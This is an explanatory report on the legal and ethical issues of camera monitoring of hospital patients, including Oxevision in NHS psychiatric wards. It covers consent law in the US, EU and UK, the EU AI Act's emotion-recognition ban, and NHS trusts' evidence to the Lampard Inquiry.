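Leaflets can hold more information than signs, but several trusts' leaflets left out the most important fact, that patients would be filmed. In November 2021, Pring (2021) reported in *‘Deep concern’ over high-tech system that allows ‘covert surveillance’ of service-users* that a patient on a women's ward run by Camden and Islington NHS Foundation Trust hadn't known that the system, Oxevision, filmed her while she slept. A local patients' group said that neither the leaflet nor the poster mentioned round-the-clock video recording, according to Stevens (2021) in *NHS Trusts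 Using “Covert Surveillance” To Monitor Patients Without Consent*. By March 2022 the trust had stopped using Oxevision, Oppenheim (2022) reported in *NHS must stop filming mental health patients in bedrooms*.

In its published answers to the Guardian, CNWL (2021), the NHS trust for central and north-west London, said it told patients about Oxevision through posters, welcome packs, talks on admission and ward meetings. But its privacy notice didn't name the system, and the trust referred to an internal operating procedure for what data it kept and for how long. The trust called its approach "layered", a term the EDPB also uses, but the EDPB would have the first layer state any storage period that might surprise people.

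Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, last reviewed in April 2025, is far more open. It tells patients that the system runs continuously when switched on, that the hospital stores clear video for 24 hours, and that authorised people may view it to investigate serious safety concerns. It includes pictures of the clear and blurred views. Patients can choose to keep the system off, and posters on the ward give the hours when staff may use it.

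However, the leaflet calls the blurred data anonymous, although the Essex assessment didn't always allow that label, and it doesn't say how long the trust keeps the data. The simplified version, Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera sensors and the care in your room*, contradicts itself. It says that the camera is on all night and that the hospital keeps the video for a day, but also that the camera "just works for 15 seconds" when staff need it. A reader could conclude that the hospital records only those 15 seconds, and the people who need the simplified version are the least likely to spot the mistake.

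Well-worded information doesn't help patients who get it late or not at all. In January 2026, Williamson reported that one NHS trust's internal review had found some cameras running before patients were told about them. The review also found that some cameras were on or off contrary to what the patient had agreed, and that some patients didn't know about the cameras at all. The ombudsman found that the Essex trust had failed to give Miss B adequate information about Oxevision.

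An easy-read leaflet from Cumbria, Northumberland, Tyne and Wear NHS Foundation Trust (2025) links to a film about the system with a QR code and tells patients to take questions to their named nurse. Patients who have no phone or can't concentrate on a film rely more on the nurse. But a nurse who doesn't know about the 24-hour buffer can't tell patients about it, so trusts need to teach staff what the leaflet contains before they hand it out.

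## When the law requires consent

The law often requires hospitals only to tell patients about a camera, not to ask their permission. A patient may have three separate decisions to make. Consent to treatment lets staff operate, give drugs or carry out an examination. Consent to filming lets the hospital point a camera at the bed. Consent to secondary use lets the hospital or its supplier use the footage for another purpose, such as training software. A patient who signs a consent form for a hip operation has not agreed to filming or secondary use.

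A surgeon who operates without consent, except in an emergency, generally commits battery, the legal wrong of unlawful touching. Filming involves no touching, so it falls mainly under privacy law, where consent is one of several possible justifications. A hospital can therefore often film a patient lawfully as part of care without the patient's agreement, but it has less freedom to reuse the footage.

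### United States

The main federal law on health information is the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which most hospitals have had to follow since 14 April 2003. It lets a hospital use identifiable health information "for its own treatment, payment, or health care operations" and makes asking for consent optional. Video that helps nurses prevent a patient's fall is part of treatment, so HIPAA doesn't require consent for it.

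Filming for other purposes usually requires written authorisation. In 2016 NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid the government $2.2 million after it let a television crew film two patients, one of whom was dying, without authorisation.

Secondary use is harder to classify, because "health care operations" include a hospital's efforts to improve its own care. Managers can review a video of a fall for that purpose without asking the patient. A supplier may use the video only as its contract with the hospital allows, but the contract may let it de-identify the video and keep that version. HIPAA's de-identification checklist requires removing full-face photographs "and any comparable images", as well as dates more precise than the year. A blurred clip that includes the date of the patient's stay would fail the checklist, although an expert could still certify that the risk of re-identification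 is very small.

Passing that test may not be enough. Hogan Lovells' *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, a law firm's overview, warns that hospitals may have to tell people about AI model training even when the recordings are fully de-identified. Using someone's likeness or voice may also require a separate waiver.

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must also meet federal conditions. One of them, in force since August 1999, reads: "The patient has the right to personal privacy." Under the government's guidance for hospital inspectors, staff on medical, surgical and intensive care units may watch live video if there is a clinical need, the patient or a representative knows about the monitoring, and visitors can't easily see the screens. The guidance requires consent for recording a patient's treatment. It isn't a statute, but a hospital that fails inspection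 can lose its Medicare funding. A system with a 24-hour rolling buffer would probably count as recording, even if staff only watch it live.

State recording laws mostly concern sound. Federal law allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees, but California, Florida and several other states generally require everyone's agreement when the conversation is private. Listening through a device can break these laws even if nobody records. A technician takes part in a conversation by talking to a patient over a fall camera's speaker, but not by leaving the microphone open while the patient talks to a visitor. The Florida intensive care team avoided this problem by keeping sound levels but no speech.

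Some states also restrict pictures. New Hampshire makes it an offence to install a device for observing or recording in a private place without the consent of the people entitled to privacy there. A hospital chain therefore can't assume that a single analysis of federal law covers all its wards.

Illinois has the best-known American law on biometric data. Since October 2008, its Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. The act exempts "information captured from a patient in a health care setting". An Illinois hospital could therefore create a patient's face template without the release that a shop or an employer would need.

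### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires every user of personal data to have a legal ground under Article 6. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board gives a hospital camera that monitors a patient's condition as an example of such use.

The exception that matters most to hospitals, Article 9(2)(h), lets them process data without the patient's consent when this is necessary for "the provision of health or social care or treatment". The hospital must act under EU or national law or a contract with a health professional, and the people responsible for the data must have a duty of secrecy. The hospital also needs an Article 6 ground, which for a public hospital is usually a task in the public interest.

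European regulators are wary of consent as a legal ground for filming. The EDPB considers it suitable for systematic monitoring only in exceptional cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV in Residential Care Settings* (2026), which covers nursing homes and residential mental health services, calls consent "generally inappropriate" there. Residents depend on the people who ask for their consent and may be unable to refuse without consequences. *Use of CCTV in care homes*, a British legal paper, describes the alternative legal grounds as essential when residents can't consent.

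The Irish approach can protect a patient better than signed consent, because the organisation must justify the camera whether or not anyone agreed to it. The Data Protection Commission expects evidence of a real and specific problem that less intrusive measures can't reasonably solve, and rejects cameras as a substitute for staff. It sets an "extremely high" threshold for bedrooms and bathrooms. Filming must stop immediately once the original reason for a camera no longer applies. The EDPB has ruled out "for your safety" as too general a purpose.

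Most hospitals will also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale use of health data. The Irish regulator recommends consulting residents, their advocates and staff, and accepts that the right conclusion may be to drop the plan. If the hospital finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before switching on the cameras.

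The health-care exception doesn't easily cover secondary use. A supplier that wants footage to develop a product for other customers isn't caring for the patient filmed, so it needs another exception, such as explicit consent or a research law with safeguards. The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will change this for much health data from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for access to data for purposes such as training algorithms, and patients will be able to opt out. The regulation covers data that medical devices generate, so it may apply to some camera systems.

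### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's health-care exception when it left the EU, and its own version of the regulation has applied since 1 January 2021. Most of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's changes to British data protection law were in force by late April 2026, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026). The Act left the health-care exception in place, so an NHS trust can satisfy data protection law without consent, but it must also comply with two other bodies of law.

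The common law duty of confidentiality, which comes from judges' decisions, requires health staff to keep patients' information private. Staff can rely on implied consent to share it for a patient's own care, because a patient who accepts treatment normally expects the nurses to read the notes. This reasoning works poorly for a bedroom camera that the patient doesn't know about, because the patient can't expect staff to use its footage. A trust could therefore have a valid ground under data protection law and still breach confidentiality.

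For other uses of identifiable information, confidentiality usually requires explicit consent. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows an exception when asking patients isn't practicable and anonymous data won't serve the purpose. The Health Research Authority decides applications for research. Blurring had not made the bedroom footage in the Oxehealth self-harm study anonymous, so the researchers would normally have needed either consent or section 251 approval.

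The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public bodies to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects everyone's "private and family life". A trust may interfere with that right only if the law permits it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is proportionate. Protecting health is a legitimate aim, so most arguments will be about proportionality. A camera that is justified for a patient who has fallen three times may not be for the patient in the next room.

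In its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, NHS England rejects using a technology on every patient on a ward and says the practice "has the potential to be unlawful". It tells staff always to seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it. If a patient lacks capacity, somebody with legal authority may consent, or staff follow a best-interests process. NHS England allows data from the technology to be used for other purposes only with informed consent or another lawful basis, such as a court order. The principles are guidance and cover only mental health wards.

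In Miss B's case, the ombudsman found that the Essex trust had failed to seek her consent, had not switched the camera off when asked, and had kept too few records to explain how it used the system in her care. Rachel Harger, a solicitor at Bindmans who represents Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that other trusts could face similar complaints. The ombudsman judges whether a service treated someone properly, so its ruling doesn't establish that filming without consent is unlawful in general.

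Harger also argued that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, patients can agree meaningfully only to something with a clinical justification, and without one, asking them is a formality. Irish and EU regulators reach much the same conclusion by requiring a hospital to show necessity first.

### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into Oxehealth after campaigners asked it to examine how the company handled patients' data, Williamson reported on 23 June 2026. The campaigners asked whether the company lawfully collected, used and kept data from NHS wards, and who had access to it. According to Hits Radio, Bindmans made the request on behalf of Stop Oxevision.

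The company replied that it works with its partners "to ensure rigorous standards of compliance" and that patient safety is its absolute priority. It said that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 cases of self-harm on the Essex trust's wards. It did not say how long it keeps video or which legal ground it relies on.

No outcome had become public by early December 2026. The ICO's *IC-364054-M6F0* (2025) records that in March 2025 the regulator refused a request for the number of complaints and impact assessments it had received about Oxehealth's technology. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), the campaign group Stop Oxevision accuses regulators of passing responsibility to one another for years. The group says its own review of trusts led NHS England to refer ten of them to the Care Quality Commission.

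The legal case may depend largely on who decides what happens to the data. A hospital that decides why and how to film is the controller and carries most of the legal duties. A supplier that only follows the hospital's instructions is a processor. If the blurred video that Oxehealth may use to improve its system is personal data, the company becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground, and patient care would be a weak one.

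The ICO has shown that it will act against suppliers as well as the organisations that hire them. In March 2025 it fined Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplies software to the NHS, £3.07 million for security failings that preceded a ransomware attack. For the most serious breaches, the law allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO can also order a company to stop using data or to delete it, which might matter more to patients than a fine.

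### Staff and visitors in the picture

Cameras that monitor patients also film nurses, cleaners, relatives and anyone else who comes in. The Florida software counted the people in the room, so its data showed how often nurses went in. A manager who used that count to check on the night shift would be using a clinical measurement for staff surveillance.

HIPAA gives nurses little protection because it covers patients' health information and excludes the records a hospital keeps as an employer. American staff have to rely on state law and their unions. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a company had to bargain with its union before installing hidden cameras at work.

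Illinois hospitals gained some protection from lawsuits in November 2023, when the state's Supreme Court decided *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*. Nurses had sued over fingerprint scanners on medication cabinets. The court held that the state's biometric law also exempts information that a hospital collects for treatment, payment or operations, even when it comes from staff. It added that this exemption doesn't cover everything collected from health workers. By that reasoning, a hospital could probably scan nurses' faces to tell them apart from the patient, but would need written releases if it used the scans to record attendance.

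In the EU, an ordinary picture of a nurse or visitor isn't health data, so the hospital needs only a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is rarely a suitable basis for filming staff, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. According to the European Data Protection Board, visitors don't consent by walking past a sign. Staff and visitors still have a right to know about the camera and to ask for footage that identifies them.

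Face recognition is much harder to justify than ordinary filming. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel that wants to recognise VIP guests who have agreed to be recognised. The software has to measure every guest's face to find the VIPs, so the system is unlawful unless all the other guests have agreed too. Deleting their templates almost immediately doesn't make the system lawful. The Florida software also measured everyone's face to find the patient's.

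A hospital could argue that the health-care exception applies, because Article 9(2)(h) doesn't say that the data must belong to the person receiving care. It would have to show that measuring a visitor's face was necessary for the patient's treatment. That would be difficult because LookDeep's software can separate patients from staff without recognising anyone. The EDPB doesn't treat sorting people into categories as biometric identification, provided the system creates no templates to single them out.

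The UK regulator, the ICO, has applied similar reasoning to staff. In February 2024 it ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to monitor attendance. The ICO found that the company had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites, City AM reported. Employers can check attendance with cards instead, but a camera that has to find one patient's face among several people has no such simple substitute.

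Recordings can also create legal trouble for the hospital. Hogan Lovells warns that if cameras record abuse or drug use by staff, a court may treat the hospital as having known about it, even if nobody watched the footage. A hospital that stores video may therefore have a duty to review it, which would further intrude on the privacy of everyone in the room.

### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work

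Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and schools, except in systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A patient's room is a nurse's workplace, so software that reads a patient's face there comes close to the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. Detecting pain probably falls outside the ban, because the act's introductory text lists happiness, sadness and anger as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. A delirium score would probably also fall outside it, since delirium isn't an emotion. A system that labelled a patient as frightened or angry would be inferring an emotion and would need the medical exception. A hospital that used the result to treat the patient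 would have a good claim to that exception.

The exception for medical or safety uses is much weaker for a nurse leaning over the bed. Reading the nurse's mood doesn't help to treat the patient, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress at work. They do allow a shop or bank to use cameras to look for suspicious customers, as long as the system doesn't track employees and has sufficient safeguards. By analogy, a hospital may use software to read patients' expressions if it makes sure that the software doesn't read the staff's.

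The order of the software's steps therefore matters. The Florida program analysed expressions only after it had identified the patient's face, but face recognition is sometimes wrong. If a nurse's face were in view for two hours a day at 15 frames a second, and the software mistook it for the patient's in 1% of frames, it would score 1,080 frames of the nurse's face each day and add them to the patient's results. A regulator might not treat an occasional error as using AI to infer a nurse's emotions, but a hospital that knew of the errors and kept the scores would find it harder to defend itself.

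This creates a conflict between two EU laws. To avoid analysing a nurse's emotions, the software has to identify which face belongs to the patient. If it does this with face recognition, it also measures the nurse's face, which falls under the GDPR's rules on biometric data. A hospital could avoid both problems by analysing only the area around the pillow, or by having the software label people by role before it examines any face. However, pillow-only analysis would miss a patient who sits up and would still include a nurse who bends close.

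Since 2 August 2026, a hospital that uses an emotion recognition system has also had to inform the people exposed to it, including staff and visitors. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the EU amended the act in 2026 but did not delay this duty. It did postpone the stricter duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include permitted emotion recognition, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Those duties include risk management, checks on training data and human oversight. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before they use such a system at work.

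High-risk software that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real, arguing that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has mainly bought itself time. The ban and the duty to inform already apply to cameras that monitor patients and nurses, but because of the delay, most of the rules on how well the software must work do not.

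### One fall camera under three sets of laws

Suppose a hospital puts a camera in a single room on a general medical ward. The software analyses each frame inside the camera and then deletes it. It alerts a nurse when the patient starts to leave the bed, and the nurse can open a live view. The camera has no microphone, doesn't recognise faces and stores nothing.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
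|---|---|---|---|
| Why the hospital can film without consent | HIPAA allows use for treatment | Public task or another Article 6 ground, plus the health-care exception | The same grounds in UK law, plus implied consent to the sharing of confidential information |
| What the patient must know | That monitoring is taking place | Purpose, people responsible, rights and the other details in a full privacy notice | The same, clearly enough that the patient expects the filming |
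| What the hospital must do first | Establish a clinical need and keep screens out of visitors' sight | Carry out an impact assessment | Carry out an impact assessment and weigh the patient's right to private life |
| What could still require consent | State law on private places | National law | Confidentiality, if staff use the pictures for anything but care |
| What changes if the system records | Medicare's guidance requires consent | The hospital must justify storage and set a time limit | The hospital must justify storage and set a time limit |

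Storing nothing makes the largest legal difference in the United States, where it can determine whether the hospital needs to ask for consent. In Europe, the harder question is whether data protection law applies at all to a camera that stores nothing. The Irish Data Protection Commission considers that live viewing without recording doesn't involve processing personal data, so the law's duties don't apply. Under a broad reading of that view, this hospital would not have to give notice or carry out an assessment.

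There are strong reasons to doubt that reading. The GDPR covers the automated collection and use of personal data, however briefly the data is kept. In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to live-streaming school lessons by video conference. The EDPB also treats live monitoring as something a hospital or shop must justify, and notes that constant watching can be more intrusive than a recording nobody views. The fall camera goes further than a live video display, because software analyzes every frame and determines when to call a nurse. The Irish guidance itself warns that sensors and smart devices are likely to process personal data.

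Relying on the exemption would save a hospital very little work, since it has to explain the camera to patients anyway. The law would apply again as soon as a nurse entered an alert in the patient's notes.

The AI Act would add little for now. A camera that detects movement towards the edge of a bed doesn't infer emotions, so the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't apply, even when a nurse is in the room. If the software counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028.

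In the UK, whether a trust needs consent also depends on the ward. On the general ward, a trust could rely on the health-care exception and a clear explanation, as long as filming this patient was proportionate. If the trust moved the same camera to a psychiatric ward, NHS England's principles would call for the patient's consent, or a documented decision on behalf of a patient who couldn't give it, even though the camera still stored nothing.

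## Asking patients who are ill, confused or detained

When a hospital needs a patient's consent to film, the patient must have the capacity to decide, understand what they are agreeing to and feel free to refuse. A signature alone isn't enough. Delirium, sedation or psychosis can take away capacity, and a patient who depends on the ward for food, medicine and permission to go home may not feel free to refuse.

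### What staff need to explain

Staff should first explain what the camera is for and what it can't do. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, Oxevision measures pulse and breathing but sends no alert when they change, as Elspeth Devanney, a director of nursing there, confirmed in the Lampard Inquiry's *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026). A patient who agrees to the camera because they expect it to summon help if their breathing slows has misunderstood what it does. Counsel also told Devanney that the system reads breathing only between 8 and 39 breaths a minute, and she didn't know whether that was right. Ward nurses may not know either, and so may be unable to tell patients.

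The patient also needs to know what staff will see. The trust's first leaflet called Oxevision "a medical device that uses an infrared-sensitive camera" to measure pulse and breathing. A reader could imagine a sensor that produces only numbers, but a nurse sees a clear picture of the patient during every reading. Staff could avoid this misunderstanding by showing the patient both the clear and the blurred view on the tablet, with a colleague in the bed.

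Patients care about what happens to the footage afterwards. McKay and Shaban (2023), in *Video based monitoring systems for hand hygiene compliance auditing*, interviewed eight Australians about cameras that would check whether staff cleaned their hands. Seven had recently been in hospital, and the eighth was the parent of two children who had. One participant wanted to know how long the hospital keeps the footage, who gets it and who owns it. An honest answer covers every copy, because a hospital that says "we delete it after a day" misleads the patient if it keeps a blurred version for two years. It also covers everyone who can see the footage, including remote observers and the supplier's engineers.

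A patient who doesn't know what will happen if they say no can't choose freely. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, staff look in every hour at night on patients under general observation, which can wake them. Staff may take camera readings instead if the patient is able to consent and agrees. The choice between a camera and checks that may wake the patient is fair as long as staff make the checks as quietly as they can, but not if the patient believes that refusing the camera will mean a longer stay.

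Staff should then explain whom to tell to change the decision and how soon the camera will be turned off. The Australians wanted to be able to opt out without penalty, either altogether or for one part of their care. They also expected a hospital to ask separately before using the cameras for anything else, such as watching for falls. Researchers in the Mayo Clinic's delirium study similarly ask for specific permission to show the video in presentations, use it in future research or share it with outside collaborators.

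One of the Australians recommended a single easy-read page with pictures of the camera and a yes-or-no question at the bottom. After going through it with the patient, the nurse can ask them to explain the camera in their own words, which is better evidence of understanding than a nod.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that an adult has capacity unless it is shown otherwise, and to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. Capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient may be able to choose lunch but not to weigh a day of stored video against the risk of a fall, and may be able to do both the next morning.

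| What staff explain | How illness can get in the way |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A delirious patient may not know they are in hospital, and a psychotic patient may have their own explanation for the camera |
| What staff see | A patient without glasses, or one who hallucinates, may not recognise the picture |
| What the hospital keeps | A sedated patient may forget the answer within minutes |
| Who looks | "Only staff" doesn't reassure someone who believes that staff are plotting against them |
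| The alternative | An exhausted patient may agree to anything that ends the conversation |
| How to withdraw | A patient on a ventilator can't speak, and one who has forgotten agreeing won't think to withdraw |

### Surrogates and delirium in intensive care

Raghu and colleagues describe how the Mayo team decides who can consent. Researchers check patients for delirium before asking them to take part. If they find delirium or dementia, they ask a legally authorised representative instead. They do the same if the patient is too drowsy or agitated, which they judge on a scale from −5 (can't be woken) to +4 (violent). Only patients who score between −1 and +1 can consent for themselves.

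A delirium test is an imperfect way to decide whom to ask. The bedside test that Raghu and colleagues call the gold standard detects 85% of delirious patients and correctly rules out delirium in 87% of the others. Suppose the team tested 100 patients, 45 of them delirious, the rate it assumed when planning the study. The test would miss about seven delirious patients, who could then sign for themselves, and researchers would unnecessarily turn to a proxy for about seven patients without delirium. At the worst miss rate in routine care, an ordinary unit would overlook about 31 of the 45. Delirium also isn't the same as incapacity, since a mildly delirious patient can sometimes make a simple choice and a patient without delirium may be too exhausted to make any.

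A proxy is supposed to decide as the patient would have, but few families have discussed being filmed in a hospital bed. Relatives may also care more about better treatment than about the embarrassment of being filmed, which the patient will feel more than they do.

By the time the Mayo team can ask a recovered patient whether to continue, it has already recorded a lot of video. The study had collected more than 34 million images from its first 150 patients by March 2025, an average of about 227,000 each. Its published consent procedure lets people leave at any time but doesn't specify whether the team then deletes their earlier images. A hospital should decide whether it will delete them before it films anyone on a proxy's consent. Only deletion gives patients the same choice they would have had at the start.

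Most people the Mayo team approached didn't enrol, and the most common reason for refusing was that patients or families didn't want to be recorded. Raghu and colleagues don't say how many gave that reason. Others weren't interested in research while in intensive care or found the study's four delirium assessments a day exhausting. The team responded by moving the camera to another part of the room, writing a sheet of frequently asked questions and rehearsing the consent conversation in front of an advisory board.

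People who fear cameras probably refuse more often, so the software is trained mostly on people who tolerate them. The Mayo study also excludes patients who need an interpreter and those who can't communicate with the researchers because they are blind, deaf or have lost their speech. Its procedure is therefore untested on some of the patients who would find the consent conversation hardest.

Delirious patients often misread their surroundings and may believe that staff mean to harm them, so a camera pointed at the bed can become part of the delusion and frighten them. This fear could also distort the measurement, because the Mayo team plans to score eight facial expressions, including fear, and the software may count a patient's fear of the camera as a sign of worse delirium. Staff should switch the camera off if the patient keeps staring at it or tries to hide from it, even if a proxy has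 consented, because consent doesn't lessen the fear.

### A form signed at admission

Most patients on general wards can decide for themselves, but hospitals often ask them at a bad moment. During admission, the South Korean hospital in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* obtained patients' written consent to be filmed. It first gave them a privacy pledge that explained the purpose of the cameras and how the hospital would use and protect the data. The pledge also explained that the cameras would always be visible, would record no sound and wouldn't be in the bathrooms, and that the system blurred the picture and had a privacy mode for procedures.

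These patients were better able to decide than most. The ward treated cancer and blood diseases, and generally didn't admit people who had substantial cognitive impairment or needed sedatives. It is less clear whether they were free to refuse. The cameras covered eight shared rooms with 38 beds, and the single rooms had none. Each shared room held four or five patients under a wide-angle lens, so staff couldn't turn the camera off for just one of them. Anyone who refused would probably have needed a single room. The study doesn't report whether the hospital offered one, what it would have cost or how many patients refused.

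Patients also couldn't suggest that a relative watch over them instead, because nurses and nursing assistants provided all the care on this ward. A person who has just been given a bed for cancer treatment is unlikely to risk losing it by objecting to a camera.

Many patients were admitted more than once. In 2023 and 2024 the ward recorded 3,315 admissions of 1,139 patients to its shared rooms, an average of nearly three each. By the third admission, patients may have signed the consent form out of routine, but they also knew what it was like to live under the camera, so that consent may have been their best informed.

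Seven of McKay and Shaban's eight participants favoured an opt-out system for hand-hygiene cameras, and only one thought that staff needed to get written consent from each patient. Health workers in the researchers' earlier interviews had predicted that patients wouldn't tolerate the cameras. However, the eight were volunteers answering questions on a video call, not arriving on a ward. They also particularly liked that the camera would record only when a member of staff was nearby, so it wouldn't film them alone or asleep, whereas a fall camera matters most when the patient is alone.

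A hospital could make camera consent more voluntary at little cost by taking it off the admission form and having a nurse ask on the ward, once the patient has a bed and has seen the room. The nurse could offer an alternative, such as a bed alarm or more frequent checks, and ask again the next day.

### NHS England's principles

Many patients on psychiatric wards can't leave. Detention under the Mental Health Act 1983 lets staff give many treatments for a mental disorder without consent, but it doesn't mean the patient lacks capacity. Staff still have to find out whether a detained patient can decide about a camera.

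NHS England's February 2025 principles for digital technologies on these wards require staff to seek consent from patients with capacity and to avoid blanket use. For a child under 16, whom the Mental Capacity Act doesn't cover, staff also have to consider whether the child is competent to decide.

If a patient can't decide, staff may use the technology only if it is the most appropriate, effective and proportionate way to treat the patient or keep them safe. They must then ask someone with legal power to decide, who can be a person with parental responsibility, someone with the patient's lasting power of attorney, or a court-appointed deputy. An adult's husband, wife or parent doesn't have this power automatically. If nobody has it, staff make a best-interests decision together with family, carers or an advocate, and must take account of the patient's own wishes and feelings.

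Capacity can come and go, so staff must assess it at the time of the decision and again if the patient's condition changes. If a patient regains capacity, staff must ask for consent before they continue using the camera. The care plan must name the technology and record why and when staff use it, what they told the patient, how they reached the decision, and what happens to the data. It must also give the date of the next review and explain how to withdraw consent. The patient gets a copy, so families and inspectors can compare the plan with what happens on the ward.

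The principles are less clear about a patient who has capacity and says no. They direct staff to seek consent, but don't make clear that a refusal is final. They also sometimes allow a hospital to interfere with one right to protect another, if it weighs the two carefully and documents its reasons. A trust that wanted to film a patient against their will could rely on that passage.

NSUN objects that the principles are vague and unenforceable. Trusts face no penalty for ignoring them, and patients have to challenge unlawful filming themselves. The group wants NHS England to halt use of the technology and write safeguards that trusts must follow.

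Earlier guidance had mixed effects. In September 2023 NHS England wrote to mental health trusts about camera monitoring. East London's trust reviewed its cameras and decided that they already complied with its own rules on seclusion. North East London's opt-in policy is dated October 2023, although the timing doesn't prove the letter caused the change.

### What the trusts told the inquiry

The policies in the table come from the Lampard Inquiry's summary of four trusts' evidence, published in July 2026, and from testimony that week about Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys.

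| Trust | How staff ask | When the camera can run without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | Camera off until the patient agrees | The patient lacks capacity and the team considers the camera to be in their best interests |
| North East London, first policy | Staff inform patients and families but don't need individual consent | The team decides that turning it off would be unsafe |
| North East London, October 2023 | Camera off until the patient agrees | Always in seclusion rooms and places of safety, the rooms for people detained by police |
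| Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys | Camera on unless the patient opts out | The team overrides the patient's decision |
| East London, seclusion only | No standard process | Clinicians don't agree to turn it off |
| South London and Maudsley, until 2022 | Signs and information sessions, with a chance to object | The trust didn't seek consent |

The policies differ most in what allows staff to overrule a patient. In Oxford's bedrooms, staff must first find that the patient lacks capacity. Under North East London's first policy, staff could overrule a patient who had capacity if they thought that switching the camera off was clinically unsafe. Counsel's closing statement to the Lampard Inquiry (2026) described a similar power at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, where the clinical team can override patients' decisions, so a patient who objects to the camera may not be able to have it turned off.

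North East London's change was also smaller than it looks, because the first policy was introduced with cameras in seclusion rooms, and those cameras still stay on at all times. The opt-in rule protects patients in ordinary bedrooms.

Oxford makes a narrower exception for seclusion. Staff still ask for consent, but can go ahead without it if doctors find that the patient lacks capacity, if the patient refuses physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and if the team agrees.

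South London and Maudsley's hardest case involved a woman known as Patient A, who lived in a unit of her own with Oxevision in every area from 2019 to 2022. The trust made a best-interests decision instead of asking for her consent. It said the system let staff monitor her health with less risk to themselves. Staff safety is different from the patient's own interest, but the two can overlap, for example when a remote reading spares the patient from being held down for a physical check.

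### When the policy and the ward disagree

Oxford Health told the inquiry that its opt-in rule had applied since the cameras were installed. However, its internal evaluation report, first submitted in February 2023, found cameras on or off contrary to what patients had agreed. Williamson reported that this happened "in most cases". The supplier had also switched on one ward's cameras too early, which the report said damaged staff credibility with patients. The trust told Williamson that it uses the system only with explicit informed consent, but its written policy allows filming without consent when a patient lacks capacity.

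The Essex trust admitted to the inquiry that its staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent" and that it should have done better. In October 2025 BBC News reported a director's evidence that staff now actively sought consent. But according to Stop Oxevision, a review of consent that year gave only "limited assurance". The trust changed to an opt-in system in 2026, after the ombudsman ruled on Miss B's complaint.

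Ellie, a former patient, told Williamson that when she protested against the camera at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, staff told her she had "no choice". She hid from it in the bathroom and slept next to the toilet. This is one person's account, and the trust says that it listens to patients' concerns and acts on them, but a patient who believes she has no choice won't use an opt-out.

The North East London trust reviewed its Oxevision cameras in 2025, while deciding whether to renew its contract for four years. The review, completed in July, found little evidence that patients' consent had been "fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion". It recommended ending the cameras' use in all bedrooms and phasing them out elsewhere. The trust has since removed them from most wards but decided in 2026 to keep them in seclusion rooms and places of safety.

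Missing records could also explain the lack of evidence, so this finding doesn't prove that staff pressured patients. But the opt-in policy had been in place for 21 months, and eight of the 13 wards with cameras in every bedroom got them after the policy took effect. The policy's wording may have contributed. It said staff should turn the system on only "in response to identified and or with consent", apparently with a word missing. A nurse could read that as permission to switch on the camera without consent if the patient had an identified need.

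Software could enforce the rule better than a policy document. It could keep each bedroom's camera off until a nurse enters the patient's name, the date and who agreed, then switch the camera off again when the patient leaves or the next review is due. This wouldn't prove that the patient agreed freely, but it would prevent the mismatch that Oxford found and leave a record for reviewers to check.

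### Whether consent can justify the camera

Rachel Harger argued to Williamson that a patient's consent can't make up for the lack of a justification for a camera. Her argument starts from what patients need to know to decide, which is what good the camera will do. If the hospital has no evidence of any benefit, staff can't truthfully offer one in return for the loss of privacy. Patients also tend to assume that a hospital wouldn't suggest something useless, so their signature reflects trust in the hospital's judgement and isn't proof that the judgement was sound.

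Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse and expert witness for the inquiry, took a similar position. She recommended that trusts use Oxevision only if it is clinically justified and appropriate, and the patient has consented. The families' lawyers went further and asked the inquiry in October 2026 to recommend suspending Oxevision on psychiatric wards across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The Essex trust had made its cameras opt-in by then, so the lawyers evidently did not think better consent was enough.

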